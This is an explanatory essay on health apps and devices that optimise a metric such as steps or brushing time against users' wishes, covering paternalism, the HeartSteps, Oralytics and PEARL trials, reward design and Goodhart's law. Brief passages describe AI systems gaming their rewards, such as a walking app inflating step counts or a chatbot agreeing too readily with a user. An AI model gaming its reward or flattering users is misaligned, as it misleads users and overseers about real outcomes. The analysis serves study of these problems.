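# Automated systems that optimise a health metric against the user's wishes

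## The conflict and the terms needed to describe it

Many devices and programs now act on people's health without a clinician choosing each action. Walking apps decide when to send a prompt, insulin pumps adjust a dose every few minutes, recommenders rank cancer treatments, and chatbots answer questions about diet and medication. Engineers build most of them around a health metric, a measured number that stands for health, such as daily steps or the share of the day that blood glucose stays within a safe range. Users often want something the metric doesn't measure, such as a night without alarms, a birthday dinner, or an end to treatment. A conflict arises when the user does not want the action that would improve the metric. The system's proper response depends on what has gone wrong, and complaints that a device is pushy or paternalistic cover several different faults.

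### A walking app and a free evening

In a hypothetical case, Ana installs a walking app after her doctor warns her about her blood pressure. A wristband counts her steps, and several times a day the software either sends a suggestion to walk or stays silent. At seven one evening she has taken 5,200 steps and a friend is coming to dinner. On earlier evenings, messages at this hour have added about 900 steps on average. The software predicts 6,100 steps if it sends a message and 5,200 if it doesn't, so it sends one, although Ana would rather sit with her friend.

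The reward is the number that engineers build a learning system to maximise, here the day's step count. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation, and the software revises it as data come in. If Ana ignores enough evening messages, the software stops sending them because its estimate of the steps they add has fallen. If she cuts dinner short to walk round the block, the software records a success, whether she enjoyed the walk or resented it.

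A real 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure comes close to this. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) designed its algorithm in *Personalized HeartSteps*. Five times a day, the last of them after dinner, the algorithm decided whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward was the logarithm of the steps the participant took in the next 30 minutes. *Did we personalize?* (2023), an analysis of 91 HeartSteps users, lists the contextual information the algorithm used: engagement with the app, recent and previous-day steps, how much activity varied at that hour, location and temperature. None of this would show whether the user was at the table with a friend.

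The designers allowed for burden, which is the time, attention or money a system takes from the user and the worry or annoyance it causes. An earlier HeartSteps study had suggested that frequent messages made later ones less effective, so Liao and colleagues made a message less likely when the participant had recently received many. The calculation included burden only as a loss of future steps, so annoyance that didn't reduce walking would not have counted. They also imposed a constraint, which is a limit that must hold whatever the system is maximising. The system sent no message if sensors suggested that the participant might be driving, however many steps the message might have gained.

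Steps are a proxy here, meaning a quantity that a system optimises in place of the thing it stands for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how trained systems exploit flaws in their rewards, calls a proxy misspecified when it ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective, which the survey takes to be what the developers want. The seven o'clock message may pass this test if the developers want Ana to be fitter, but it may fail if they want her life to go well. The test does not require them to want that.

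Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop being a good measure once people turn it into a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, traces the law to Charles Goodhart's remark of 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". If Ana paces the kitchen swinging her arm until the app's messages stop, her step count will be a worse guide to her fitness than it was before she had the app. How fast a proxy diverges from its goal is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on why the two were correlated.

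### Paternalism, soft and hard

Paternalism means acting against a person's expressed wish, for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will improve their welfare or otherwise serve their interests. The entry calls the interference condition the trickiest, and it is hard to apply to Ana's app because a message she can swipe away hardly limits her liberty. The message looks more like a nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a change in how choices are presented that forbids nothing and barely changes incentives.

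Suppose instead that Ana has told the app to stay silent after dinner and it sends the message anyway. The system then overrides her, meaning that it acts against her instruction. A user can also override a system by cancelling its action. The system's override is paternalistic if the justification is Ana's own health.

Medical ethics distinguishes between soft and hard paternalism. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) defines soft paternalism as overriding someone whose information or capacity to decide is reduced, and hard paternalism as overriding someone who is competent and informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and will let him go if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him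 even if he knows.

Sunstein uses the same words differently, calling paternalism soft when it preserves freedom of choice, whatever the person's state of mind. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) compares the two usages on the case of a compulsory waiting period. The delay can count as soft on Sunstein's definition, because the option remains open. It is not fully soft on the older definition, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced, because it also holds up people who have already thought the matter through. An app that made Ana wait a day before she could switch off its reminders would raise the same question. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "weak" and "strong" as synonyms for soft and hard, while the encyclopedia reserves "weak" for interference with a person's means and "strong" for interference with their ends.

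### What makes it automated

A doctor who overrules a patient makes a judgement about that patient, usually in the same room, and the patient can argue. In an automated system, someone has already made the judgement and written it into an objective before the user starts using the system. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, points out that even when an app chooses its own methods, its programmers supply its definition of health as a set of numbers. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* similarly points out that when developers of therapy tools choose an objective function, they decide which outcomes are worth improving and what counts as an error.

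Learning does not undo this, because a system like Ana's adapts its policy to her, sometimes very closely, but does not change the reward its designers set. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that a clinical trial often requires the team to specify the whole learning algorithm in advance, since a change midway could invalidate the results. The HeartSteps researchers have changed the reward, but they did so between deployments.

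*Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls it "machine paternalism" when the choice of a value to maximise shuts out other values that may matter to the patient. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments by length of life and not by quality of life. The article's remedy is a doctor who understands what the software maximises and discusses it with the patient. That may work in a hospital, but Ana uses her wristband without a doctor.

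One objection to the word "paternalism" is that Ana consented when she installed the app. Kühler answers that agreeing to use an app does not mean agreeing to each influence it exerts, especially one the user cannot see, such as a diet app silently dropping certain foods from its suggestions. Some would go further than the consent objection and count a health app that a person has chosen as part of that person's own will. Another objection is that software has no intentions, and so cannot act for anyone's good. Kühler replaces the requirement of intention with one of goal-directed behaviour. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, concedes that this is paternalism without a "pater", but asks how anyone could tell whether the restriction serves the user or the provider. If the company tuned the evening message to keep Ana opening the app, her welfare was never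 the reason for it, and the right complaint is manipulation rather than paternalism.

### Three gaps between the number and the person

People who object to an automated health system may be objecting to any of three gaps, and closing one does little to close the others.

The metric may measure health poorly. Ana's wristband can count a wave of the hand as a step, and it may record little activity during an hour of cycling. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes a far more serious case, in which an algorithm selected patients for extra care using past medical spending as a proxy for need. Black patients used fewer services than equally sick White patients, so the algorithm underestimated their need and the programmes took in too few of them. Such mismeasurement can cause grave injustice, but nobody is overriding a person's wishes for their own good. The patients and the designers both want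 care to go to the sickest, and a better measure would help achieve that.

Health may not be what the user values most. A system that measured Ana's heart and arteries perfectly would still recommend the walk, and she would still prefer her friend's company. Better measurement cannot resolve this conflict, because it is about what matters. Surveys show how far older people's priorities can differ from maximising survival. In *Older people’s goals of care in relation to frailty status*, 31% of 1,278 participants rated extending life as very important, against 84% for staying independent. They rated each goal separately, so they could rate one highly without lowering another. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues (2025) asked 333 volunteers aged 50 and over at a Dutch fair to imagine having a life-threatening illness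 and choose between pairs of treatments. Most put independence ahead of life expectancy, and roughly a quarter did the reverse.

A British survey, *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions*, had the opposite result. Of the 884 respondents who traded the outcomes off against one another, 44% put staying alive first and 33% put independence first. The surveys' samples and methods differ too much to say which ranking is typical. The spread within each survey matters more to a designer, because any single ranking built into a system will be wrong for many of its users. A system that put staying alive first, the most common choice in the British survey, would have the wrong first priority for 56% of those 884 respondents.

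A system is paternalistic when it acts on its metric against the user's wishes and for the user's good. If the user is competent and informed, this is hard paternalism. A difference in values alone is not enough. A bathroom scale is not paternalistic, because it measures something its owner may not care about but does not act on the measurement.

Users may ask for something they would not want on reflection. A stated preference is what a person says they want, a revealed preference is what their choices suggest, and a considered preference is what they would want after informed reflection. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes Alice, a patient who says she prefers a longer life to comfort because she hopes to see her granddaughter born. If chemotherapy is unlikely to give her that much time, her stated preference for it rests on a mistaken forecast, and she might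 choose palliative care once she knew. Telling her so is ordinary good medicine. Withholding the chemotherapy until she understands the likely outcome would be soft paternalism, and refusing it when she understands and still wants it would be hard paternalism.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems designed to support human flourishing, leaves open when such a system may resist a stated preference for the sake of longer-term flourishing. Almost any clash of values can be redescribed as a failure to reflect, which makes hard paternalism look soft. Ana says she wants her evening, but someone could claim that she would want the walk if she thought about her arteries. A system that observes steps and location has little evidence about whether she has failed to reflect or has different values. Kühler doubts that a health app could check whether a user is deciding autonomously. Hofmann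 replies that software can test whether people have understood the key facts before they decide. This is true, but someone can pass a test on the facts of heart disease and still prefer dinner.

### Views of welfare

The second and third gaps raise the question of welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Health is one part of it, and philosophers disagree about the rest. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want or, in a common variant, what they would want if fully informed. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and freedom, are good for people whether or not they want them. If the list includes making one's own decisions, every override reduces the user's welfare in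 one respect, even when it improves their health.

### Three kinds of system

Where the judgement about the user's good is located, and so where a user could challenge it, depends on how the system works.

HeartSteps learns from a reward, which is a number chosen by its designers. They also choose the available actions, and the software works out from data which action raises the reward in each situation. Its behaviour can surprise the people who built it. The reward defines what counts as good for Ana within the system.

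An automated insulin pump typically follows a fixed control rule. It reads a glucose sensor every few minutes, compares the reading and its trend with a target, and computes a dose from a formula that engineers wrote. Some pumps adjust their settings to the wearer's recent insulin use, but they do not experiment on the wearer to find which doses score higher. The target and the dose limits contain the judgement about what is good for the wearer. The pump also acts directly on the body, which matters for Kühler's view that a health app can be paternalistic in the hard sense only when it controls something in the user's surroundings. A walking app can only send messages, whereas a pump can keep delivering insulin its wearer does not want.

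Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no single number that stands for the user's health. Developers train a model on large amounts of text, then train it further with a reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes rewards built from human ratings, ratings by other AI systems or automatic checks. The company that deploys the model adds written instructions, such as to encourage users to reach a daily step goal. If Ana types that she is staying in tonight, the reply depends on that instruction, her words and the habits the training produced. Ratings are also a proxy, because an answer can earn a high rating by looking helpful even if it isn't. A chatbot may therefore fail Ana in the opposite way to the walking app, by agreeing too readily that she should skip her walk tonight and again tomorrow.

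## From a health goal to a reward

To make a learning system pursue a health goal, designers first choose a metric that sensors can record. They then turn the metric into a reward, often adding terms for other things they care about. As the system acts, its policy comes to favour the actions that have earned the most reward.

The team behind Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, has published its reasoning in unusual detail. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, leaving 72 for analysis. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with built-in sensors and installed the app. An hour before each participant's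 usual morning and evening brushing times, an algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, making 140 decisions per person over 70 days.

The algorithm chose only whether to send a message. If it chose to send one, other software picked the message at random from three categories listed in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024). Messages in one category told participants they had won a gift, and those in another told them they had won a gift for their favourite charity. The third category was a question and answer in the morning and feedback on earlier brushing in the evening.

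### Brushing quality as the metric

Tooth decay and gum disease usually take longer than 70 days to develop, so the team needed something that would respond to a prompt within hours. They chose the quality of the next brushing session. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define it as

Q = min(B − P, 180)

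where B is the number of seconds the person brushed and P is the number of those seconds in which they pressed too hard. Someone who brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 130. Someone who brushes for five minutes with perfect pressure scores 180, because the formula takes the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets.

The team anticipated that the algorithm might optimise for over-brushing and added the cap to prevent this. Without it, a prompt that stretched a session from three minutes to six would earn the same reward as one that led a user to brush for three minutes instead of not at all. The cap is fairly loose, since Q keeps rising for a full minute past the 120 seconds that dentists recommend.

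Most of the room for improvement was in missed sessions. Participants did not brush at all in 47.7% of the trial's sessions. When they did brush, they scored about 131 on average, but with missed sessions counted as zeros, the mean was about 69. A prompt that gets a person to brush can therefore add far more than a prompt that makes a session longer.

The metric leaves out some of what a dentist would look for. The team considered including how evenly people brushed the four quadrants of the mouth, since someone could brush for two minutes and clean only the front teeth. They dropped it because the toothbrush could record it only over a Bluetooth connection, with the user standing near the docking station, and the data were present for only about 82% of sessions in a pilot. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, which uses Oralytics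 as a case study, notes that the app does show users their distribution across quadrants. But improving that distribution did not increase the algorithm's reward. Q also does not account for flossing or sugar, and a participant who took an ordinary toothbrush on holiday would score zero.

These omissions belong to the first of the three gaps, the one between the metric and health. They result mostly from a preference for passive measures, which a device collects without the user having to do anything. Passive measures suit the algorithm because it has to update itself without staff intervention. It therefore requires a reward for nearly every decision, and a measure missing for one session in five would leave too many decisions without one. The toothbrush also sends its data to the researchers' servers whether or not the participant opens the app. Questionnaires would depend on the participant's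 willingness to answer, and answering them twice a day would be a burden. But a system that relies on passive measures can reward only what a sensor detects, so a toothbrush that measures pressure on the gums would still miss a user's irritation at a message.

### A learner that looks one step ahead

The Oralytics algorithm is a contextual bandit, which estimates the immediate reward of each action in the present context and uses those estimates to choose one. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to find out which pays best while wasting as little money as possible on the others. In the contextual version, the payouts depend on circumstances the gambler can observe before pulling a lever.

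In Oralytics, the two possible actions are sending a prompt and not sending one. The context is the time of day, the person's brushing quality and how often they received prompts over the past week, and whether they opened the app the day before.

A bandit algorithm is designed on the assumption that its current choice doesn't affect the contexts it will meet later, which is plainly false when people receive phone notifications. Suppose a prompt adds ten seconds to tonight's brushing but leads the user to ignore the next week's prompts. A bandit will count the ten seconds but not the effect on the following week. The usual alternative is a learner that models the situation as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state from which the next decision starts. Such a learner could in principle learn that prompts wear people out.

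The team chose a bandit, the simpler method, for two reasons. A model of how every action changes every later state has many more parameters, and 140 noisy observations per person are too few to estimate them. Bandits are also more dependable, and the algorithm had to run for months without repairs that might invalidate the trial, updating on time every week and always producing a decision.

Scarce data also led the team to pool everyone's results into a single model. Two people in the same context therefore had the same chance of receiving a prompt, even if one had always responded to prompts and the other never had. Trella and colleagues later checked this choice by simulating the trial both ways. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the pooled algorithm and 69.4 with a separate algorithm for each person, so pooling did not reduce brushing in the simulations. It did limit personalisation.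 The algorithm adapted to a participant's recent brushing and app use, but it could not learn that a particular participant hated being prompted.

The algorithm decided whether to send a prompt using a variant of Thompson sampling, a method in which the learner keeps a range of plausible values for the benefit of an action and takes the action more often as more of that range becomes favourable. The designers also kept the probability of sending between 0.2 and 0.8 so that, after the trial, they could compare prompted and unprompted sessions in every context. Even if the algorithm had become certain that prompts were useless to a participant, it would still have sent one at a fifth of decision times, or about 28 over the 70 days, for the sake of the research rather than the participant's health.

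### Putting a price on a message

To make up for the bandit's short sight, the designers changed its reward. Instead of Q, the algorithm received

R = Q − C

where C is a cost that applies only when it sends a message. Trella and colleagues call R a surrogate reward. The algorithm learned from R, but the team judged it by the total of Q, with nothing taken off for messages. They deliberately gave the learner a slightly wrong objective because they expected it to score better on the right one.

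The cost depends on two running averages over the last 14 decision times, or one week. One is the person's recent brushing quality, on a scale from 0 to 180. The other is the recent dose, the share of decision times when the person received a prompt, from 0 to 1. Both averages give more weight to recent events, and by the paper's formula the latest session contributes about 11% of the average and the session a week ago about 4%.

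The rule for the cost has two parts:

- add w₁ if recent quality is above b = 111 and recent dose is above a₁ = 0.5;
- add w₂ if recent dose is above a₂ = 0.8.

The team's experts chose the thresholds. The value 111 is the median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people, with any session over two minutes counted as two minutes. The dose threshold is lower for people who already brush well because the team believed that messages annoy them more easily. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the penalty for each kind of excess, in the same units as brushing quality. The team originally planned to set both at 100, but lowered them to 80 and 40 before the main trial.

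| Recent quality | Recent dose | Cost as planned (100, 100) | Cost as finally set (80, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | up to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| up to 111 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| above 111 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| up to 111 | above 0.8 | 100 | 40 |
| above 111 | above 0.8 | 200 | 120 |

A hypothetical participant, Ben, has a recent quality of 115 and a recent dose of 0.6. Tonight the algorithm predicts a quality of 122 if it sends a prompt and 110 if it stays silent. The planned weights subtract 100 from the value of sending, leaving 22, and the final weights subtract 80, leaving 42, so silence scores higher under both. If Ben had been brushing for ten seconds less, his recent quality would be 105, which is below the threshold. The algorithm would then subtract nothing, and he would get the prompt because sending would score 122 against 110 for silence.

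The penalties are large compared with the effect a prompt can have. Above the thresholds for good brushers, a prompt would have to add more than 80 seconds on average to be worth sending, which is unlikely for someone who already brushes well. The penalty therefore works almost like a ban on prompts when Ben is at 115, and it does not apply when he is at 105.

The deployed algorithm's decisions changed less abruptly than in this calculation. The researchers subtracted the cost from the rewards the algorithm learned from, rather than having it look up the cost before each decision. The algorithm fitted a linear model to the results, which allowed for a gradual decline in the value of prompting but no sudden step. The limits on the probabilities also applied, so Ben would have had at least a one in five chance of a prompt even when the case against prompting was clearest.

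### Burden counted in seconds of brushing

The paper presents C as a measure of user burden. Its derivation gives the term a narrower meaning. The authors start from the Bellman equation, the standard formula for weighing present reward against future reward. According to that equation, a learner with full foresight should send a message when

gain in Q now > loss of future value caused by sending

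The future value is the expected total of all later brushing quality. A bandit treats the right-hand side as zero. The designers use C in its place and call it a crude proxy.

An annoyance therefore warrants a penalty only if it reduces later brushing. Suppose prompts irritate both Ben and another participant, Carla. Ben begins to swipe them away unread and misses more sessions. Carla reads each one and brushes exactly as before. Prompting Ben reduces his future brushing, and the penalty should reflect that loss. Prompting Carla causes no such loss, so the correct penalty is zero, however strong her irritation. The formula would in fact penalise prompts to both of them once they passed the thresholds, because it counts prompts and does not distinguish between the two users. But if every user were like Carla, a designer who tuned the weights to maximise brushing would have no reason to set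 them above zero.

Trella and colleagues built artificial users from the records of 13 people who had used the same kind of toothbrush without receiving any messages. They had no data on the effect of a message, so they had to invent it. The artificial users became less responsive after too many messages and recovered if the messages were reduced for a week. In separate simulations, their responsiveness fell to 80%, 50% or zero. The team tried a grid of weights in each case and scored them by total brushing, both for the average user and for a user at the 25th percentile.

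Setting both weights to zero gave the worst result in every case, which is good evidence that a bandit needs some such correction if messages wear people out. The more that messages reduced later responsiveness, the higher the best weights were. When responsiveness fell only to 80%, the best value of w₁ was zero, because the extra brushing outweighed the slight loss of responsiveness. The w₁ term then gave no protection to an artificial user who brushed well and was tired of messages but still responded almost as much.

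The simulations cannot show that the thresholds are in the right place, because the artificial users lost responsiveness at exactly the points where the cost formula starts to apply a penalty, above a dose of 0.5 for good brushers and 0.8 for everyone. If real people tire at 0.3, the simulations would not have revealed it. The simulations also assume that a message never makes the next session worse, because the researchers considered the opposite unreasonable. The model therefore leaves out adults who put off brushing because an app has just told them to do it.

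The team later reduced the weights on the penalty without removing it. Their reasons for both choices concerned brushing, which is another sign of what the penalty was for. In pilot data from nine people, those who had recently received more prompts brushed for longer, which suggested that no penalty was necessary. But the same data implied that sending a prompt made people brush less. The team thought this made no sense, so they placed limited trust in the pilot and settled on lower weights that still did well in simulation.

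Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues list excessive messaging among the harms an algorithm can do to participants, because it interrupts their normal activities and may lead them to drop out. The team guarded against this outside the reward. Every day, staff checked how many prompts each participant had received, and the software alerted engineers immediately if the algorithm selected more prompts than a set maximum or fewer than a set minimum. By spring 2024 the algorithm had caused no problem of this severity. This kind of constraint protects Carla as well as Ben because it does not depend on their brushing. But it works by counting messages, and the right number for one person may be far too many for another.

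The same concern for a minimum meant that people who stopped using the app still received prompts. A phone could fetch new decisions only when its owner opened the app, so the system gave each phone a schedule for the whole 70 days in case the owner never opened it again. The first two weeks used the information available when the system drew up the schedule. After that, the schedule sent prompts with a probability of one half, whatever the participant had done. The protocol also required staff to text anyone who had not opened the app for five days, and to telephone after another five. This is sensible in a trial, because participants have agreed to take part and a lack of contact may just be a technical fault. In a consumer product, someone who had given up on the app in irritation would keep getting random prompts every day or so.

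### Delayed burden in HeartSteps

HeartSteps, the walking trial described earlier, accounted for delayed burden with a term in the algorithm's calculation instead of a separate reward. According to Trella and colleagues, that term depended only on the messages already sent. Two walkers with the same message history therefore got the same correction, even if one walked ten thousand steps a day and the other one thousand.

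The Oralytics cost also depends on how well the person has been brushing. It discourages prompts to good brushers sooner, which seems right if they need less help. But people who brush badly can receive prompts at up to 80% of decision times before any cost applies. Some of them will have forgotten, and may be glad of a reminder. Others may have decided that they don't care much about brushing, and they will get the most messages. The cost is the same for both groups because their toothbrushes produce the same data.

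The Oralytics team adds that the HeartSteps team did not test their correction in simulations where messages had delayed effects, and gave little guidance on how to set its size. This is one team's account of another's work, although the statistician Susan Murphy was a member of both. Both systems measure burden as a loss in the behaviour they promote, which is steps for HeartSteps and seconds of brushing for Oralytics.

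### What the learners achieved

An algorithm can fail to learn anything in 70 days, so Trella and colleagues tested whether Oralytics had found real differences between contexts or had only followed noise. For each of 16 contexts, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that context, then compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial. If the real estimates differed greatly from the simulated ones, chance was unlikely to explain the difference.

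The algorithm had learned that a prompt helps in the evening when a person has been brushing poorly (around 28 seconds on the running average), has received few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt does not help in the morning when the person has been brushing for around 100 seconds, has received prompts at 45% of recent decision times and did open the app. Both patterns passed the test. A third pattern looked just as convincing on a graph but failed. The estimated benefit of morning prompts rose through the trial for poor brushers who had received a fair number of prompts and had not opened the app, but it rose in much the same way in simulations where there was no benefit.

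These results concern what the algorithm learned, and an algorithm can find real differences between contexts without improving anyone's brushing by much. The team published them before its prespecified analysis of whether prompts improved brushing across the trial. They planned a second phase, a randomised controlled trial with a redesigned algorithm, for spring 2025. Later work has used the first-phase data to study the timing of prompts. *SigmaScheduling (2025)* uses the brushing records of 68 participants to test a method for choosing decision times, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors (2026)* examines when to prompt a habit. The original trial set its prompt times from the routines participants described before it began. A prompt that arrives after someone has brushed burdens them without any benefit, and adjusting w₁ and w₂ will not fix this problem.

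The PEARL trial is clearer evidence on whether a learning algorithm can change a metric. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups. One group received no messages, and the other three received messages from the same bank of 155. The first of these three got messages picked at random, the second got messages picked by fixed rules based on a survey about what kept each person from exercising, and the third got messages picked by a learning algorithm. Because all three groups drew on the same messages, comparing them separates the benefit of learning from the benefit of being messaged at all.

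The main analysis covered 7,711 people, who averaged about 5,600 steps a day at the start. After one month, the group with the learning algorithm was walking 296 more steps a day than the group without messages, 218 more than the group with random messages and 238 more than the group with fixed rules. After two months, its lead over the group without messages was 210 steps a day. The 296-step gain is about 5% of the starting average. That is modest, but the study's design makes it credible, and a company could deliver it to millions of people for very little money.

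For a designer who cares about the user's wishes, the comparison with random messages matters most. People walked more when the messages and their timing were chosen better than when the same messages were sent at random, so the designer has a health benefit to weigh against the burden of adaptive messaging. As with Ana's walk round the block, the step counts don't show whether people enjoyed the extra walking or resented it.

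### When the reward is attention

Walking and brushing teeth are activities that improve health, but some systems use a reward further from the goal. In one trial of an app for people on a low-sodium diet, the algorithm received a reward when the participant opened the app. This is easy to record because the phone logs every opening automatically, whereas measuring salt intake means asking people to keep a food diary or collect urine samples, and few would do either every day for months. Opening the app is also a plausible first step towards eating less salt, since people have to read the advice before they can follow it.

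But the reward is now one step further from health. An algorithm can raise the number of app openings by sending messages that arouse curiosity or mild alarm, and it will learn to send more of them if they work, whether or not anyone eats less salt. A user who has learned which foods to avoid and no longer needs the app counts as a failure, whereas with Q, a user who brushes well every day without looking at a phone counts as a complete success.

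In a research trial, the people who choose such a reward would still prefer a better one. They usually measure the health outcome separately, so they can tell if openings rose but salt intake did not fall. The philosopher Marijn Sax (2021), in *Optimization of what?*, argues that commercial health apps are different. They invite users to optimise their health, but their makers optimise the apps for engagement, because income from subscriptions, advertising or data depends on people coming back. In Sax's view, the apps use people's wish to be healthy to hold their attention, and he regards such apps as manipulative.

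A defender of these companies can reply that engagement and health often go together. People who abandon an exercise app in the first week get nothing from it, and a company whose app does no good may lose its customers. This is a fair point about the early weeks, but it is weaker for a user who has formed the habit and could do without the app, because leaving is then in her interest but not in the company's. Sax's argument holds even if the app harms no one's health, as long as engagement takes priority when the two diverge. A company's choice of reward is fairly direct evidence of whether it does.

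Oralytics is a practical example of the alternative. Its reward gave no credit for opening the app, even though the system worked better when people did, and it included a penalty for prompting people who were already doing well. The algorithm learned that morning prompts did not help people who were brushing for nearly as long as dentists advise and had opened the app the day before. An algorithm rewarded for attention would have had no reason to consider how long these people brushed, and would have treated them as the best people to prompt because they had opened the app.

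## What happens when a health metric is optimised hard

The learning algorithm in the PEARL trial raised step counts by about 5%, and few people would worry that a gain of that size had harmed their health. A system with more data, finer control or a direct effect on the body can push a metric much further. A number that tracked health over its usual range may then keep improving while health stays flat or gets worse. The user's welfare can start to fall even sooner, because it includes things the metric leaves out.

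### Four forms of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted failures under Goodhart's law into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

The regressional form arises because a proxy mixes the goal with error, so a system that picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. Suppose a walking app tries 20 messages for a week each and keeps the one followed by the most steps, 400 more than the average message. Part of that lead is luck, such as good weather that week. If luck accounts for half the variance in the scores, and both luck and true effects follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the message's real lead is 200 steps. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form to handle, since a statistician can shrink the estimate in this way. The app has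 still chosen a good message but overestimated its effect.

Whether error merely disappoints or does real damage depends on how extreme the errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest possible case,

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the error follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law applies only very weakly. If very large errors are more common than equally large values of the goal, in a precise sense (the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail), then M and G become negatively correlated among the highest values of M. Step counts show how this could happen. Among people whose wristbands record 8,000 to 12,000 steps a day, a higher count usually means more walking. Among the few whose wristbands record 60,000, many will be drummers or have a faulty sensor, and a system that searched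 for whatever produces the highest counts would end up studying them.

In the extremal form, the link between proxy and goal changes outside the range where it was observed. For someone who is very overweight, losing a kilogram usually improves health. An app that rewarded each lost kilogram, with no lower limit on weight, would eventually reward its user for becoming dangerously thin. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger. The cap on brushing quality in Oralytics guards against this problem.

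The causal form occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a system may learn to reward length, and the model then writes longer answers that are no better. A medical example is HDL, the so-called good cholesterol. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks, so drug companies developed medicines to raise it. Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues tested one such drug against a placebo in more than 15,000 patients (*Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome*, 2012). The drug raised HDL by roughly a third but did not reduce heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease.

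In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, someone games the proxy. If an insurer offers a discount for 10,000 steps a day, some customers will attach the tracker to a dog. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the term "adversarial" to a trained system that manipulates its own reward. A walking app would do this if it learned to advise people to wear the band on the hand they use most, so that other hand movements are counted as steps.

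A remedy for one of these forms may be useless against another. More data will reduce the effect of luck on the message scores, but more data on HDL and heart attacks would only have confirmed a real correlation. It took an experiment to show that raising HDL with this drug did not help.

### When the objective leaves something out

A metric can also measure one good thing perfectly and omit another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this mathematically. In the paper's model, a system acts for a person who values all L attributes of the world. The system's reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L, and it never stops optimising that reward. Resources are limited, so once none are left unused, increasing one attribute means reducing another.

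Under these assumptions, the system takes resources from whatever the reward omits, because doing so doesn't lower its reward. The omitted attributes end up as low as they can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the person's overall utility falls without limit. Roughly, this happens when losing the omitted attributes can do more harm than any gain in the rewarded ones can make up for.

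In a much smaller version of the problem, Ana has four free hours on a Saturday and divides them between exercise, e, and company, s. Her welfare is √e + √s, so she values both equally and each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. She starts with one hour of exercise and three of company, and a system that rewards only exercise moves her hours from company to exercise.

| Hours of exercise | Hours of company | Ana's welfare |
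|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 |

The first extra hour makes Ana better off. The second cancels that gain, and the third leaves her worse off than if she had never installed the system. The reward rises by the same amount at each step, so the system has no signal that anything changed at two hours. A designer who tested it only on people who exercised too little would see their welfare improve and might reasonably conclude that exercise was a good objective.

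The turning point depends on the user. If Ana cared twice as much about company, her welfare would be √e + 2√s and would peak at 0.8 hours of exercise. Every minute beyond one hour would then make her life worse, but the system would treat her no differently.

The damage is limited in this example because Ana still gets 2.00 from exercise when she spends no time with friends. With ln e + ln s in place of the square roots, her welfare would be 1.10 at one hour of exercise, 1.39 at two and −0.94 at 3.9, and it would fall without limit as her time with friends approached zero. This is the severe case in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis. The logarithmic form suits things a person cannot do without, such as sleep, better than it suits a Saturday visit.

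The assumptions behind this result can fail in ways that help the user. Ana might walk with her friend and get exercise and company in the same hour. Fitness might also give her more energy for company later. She would probably start ignoring the app's messages long before the fourth hour, so the result applies more strongly to a device such as an insulin pump.

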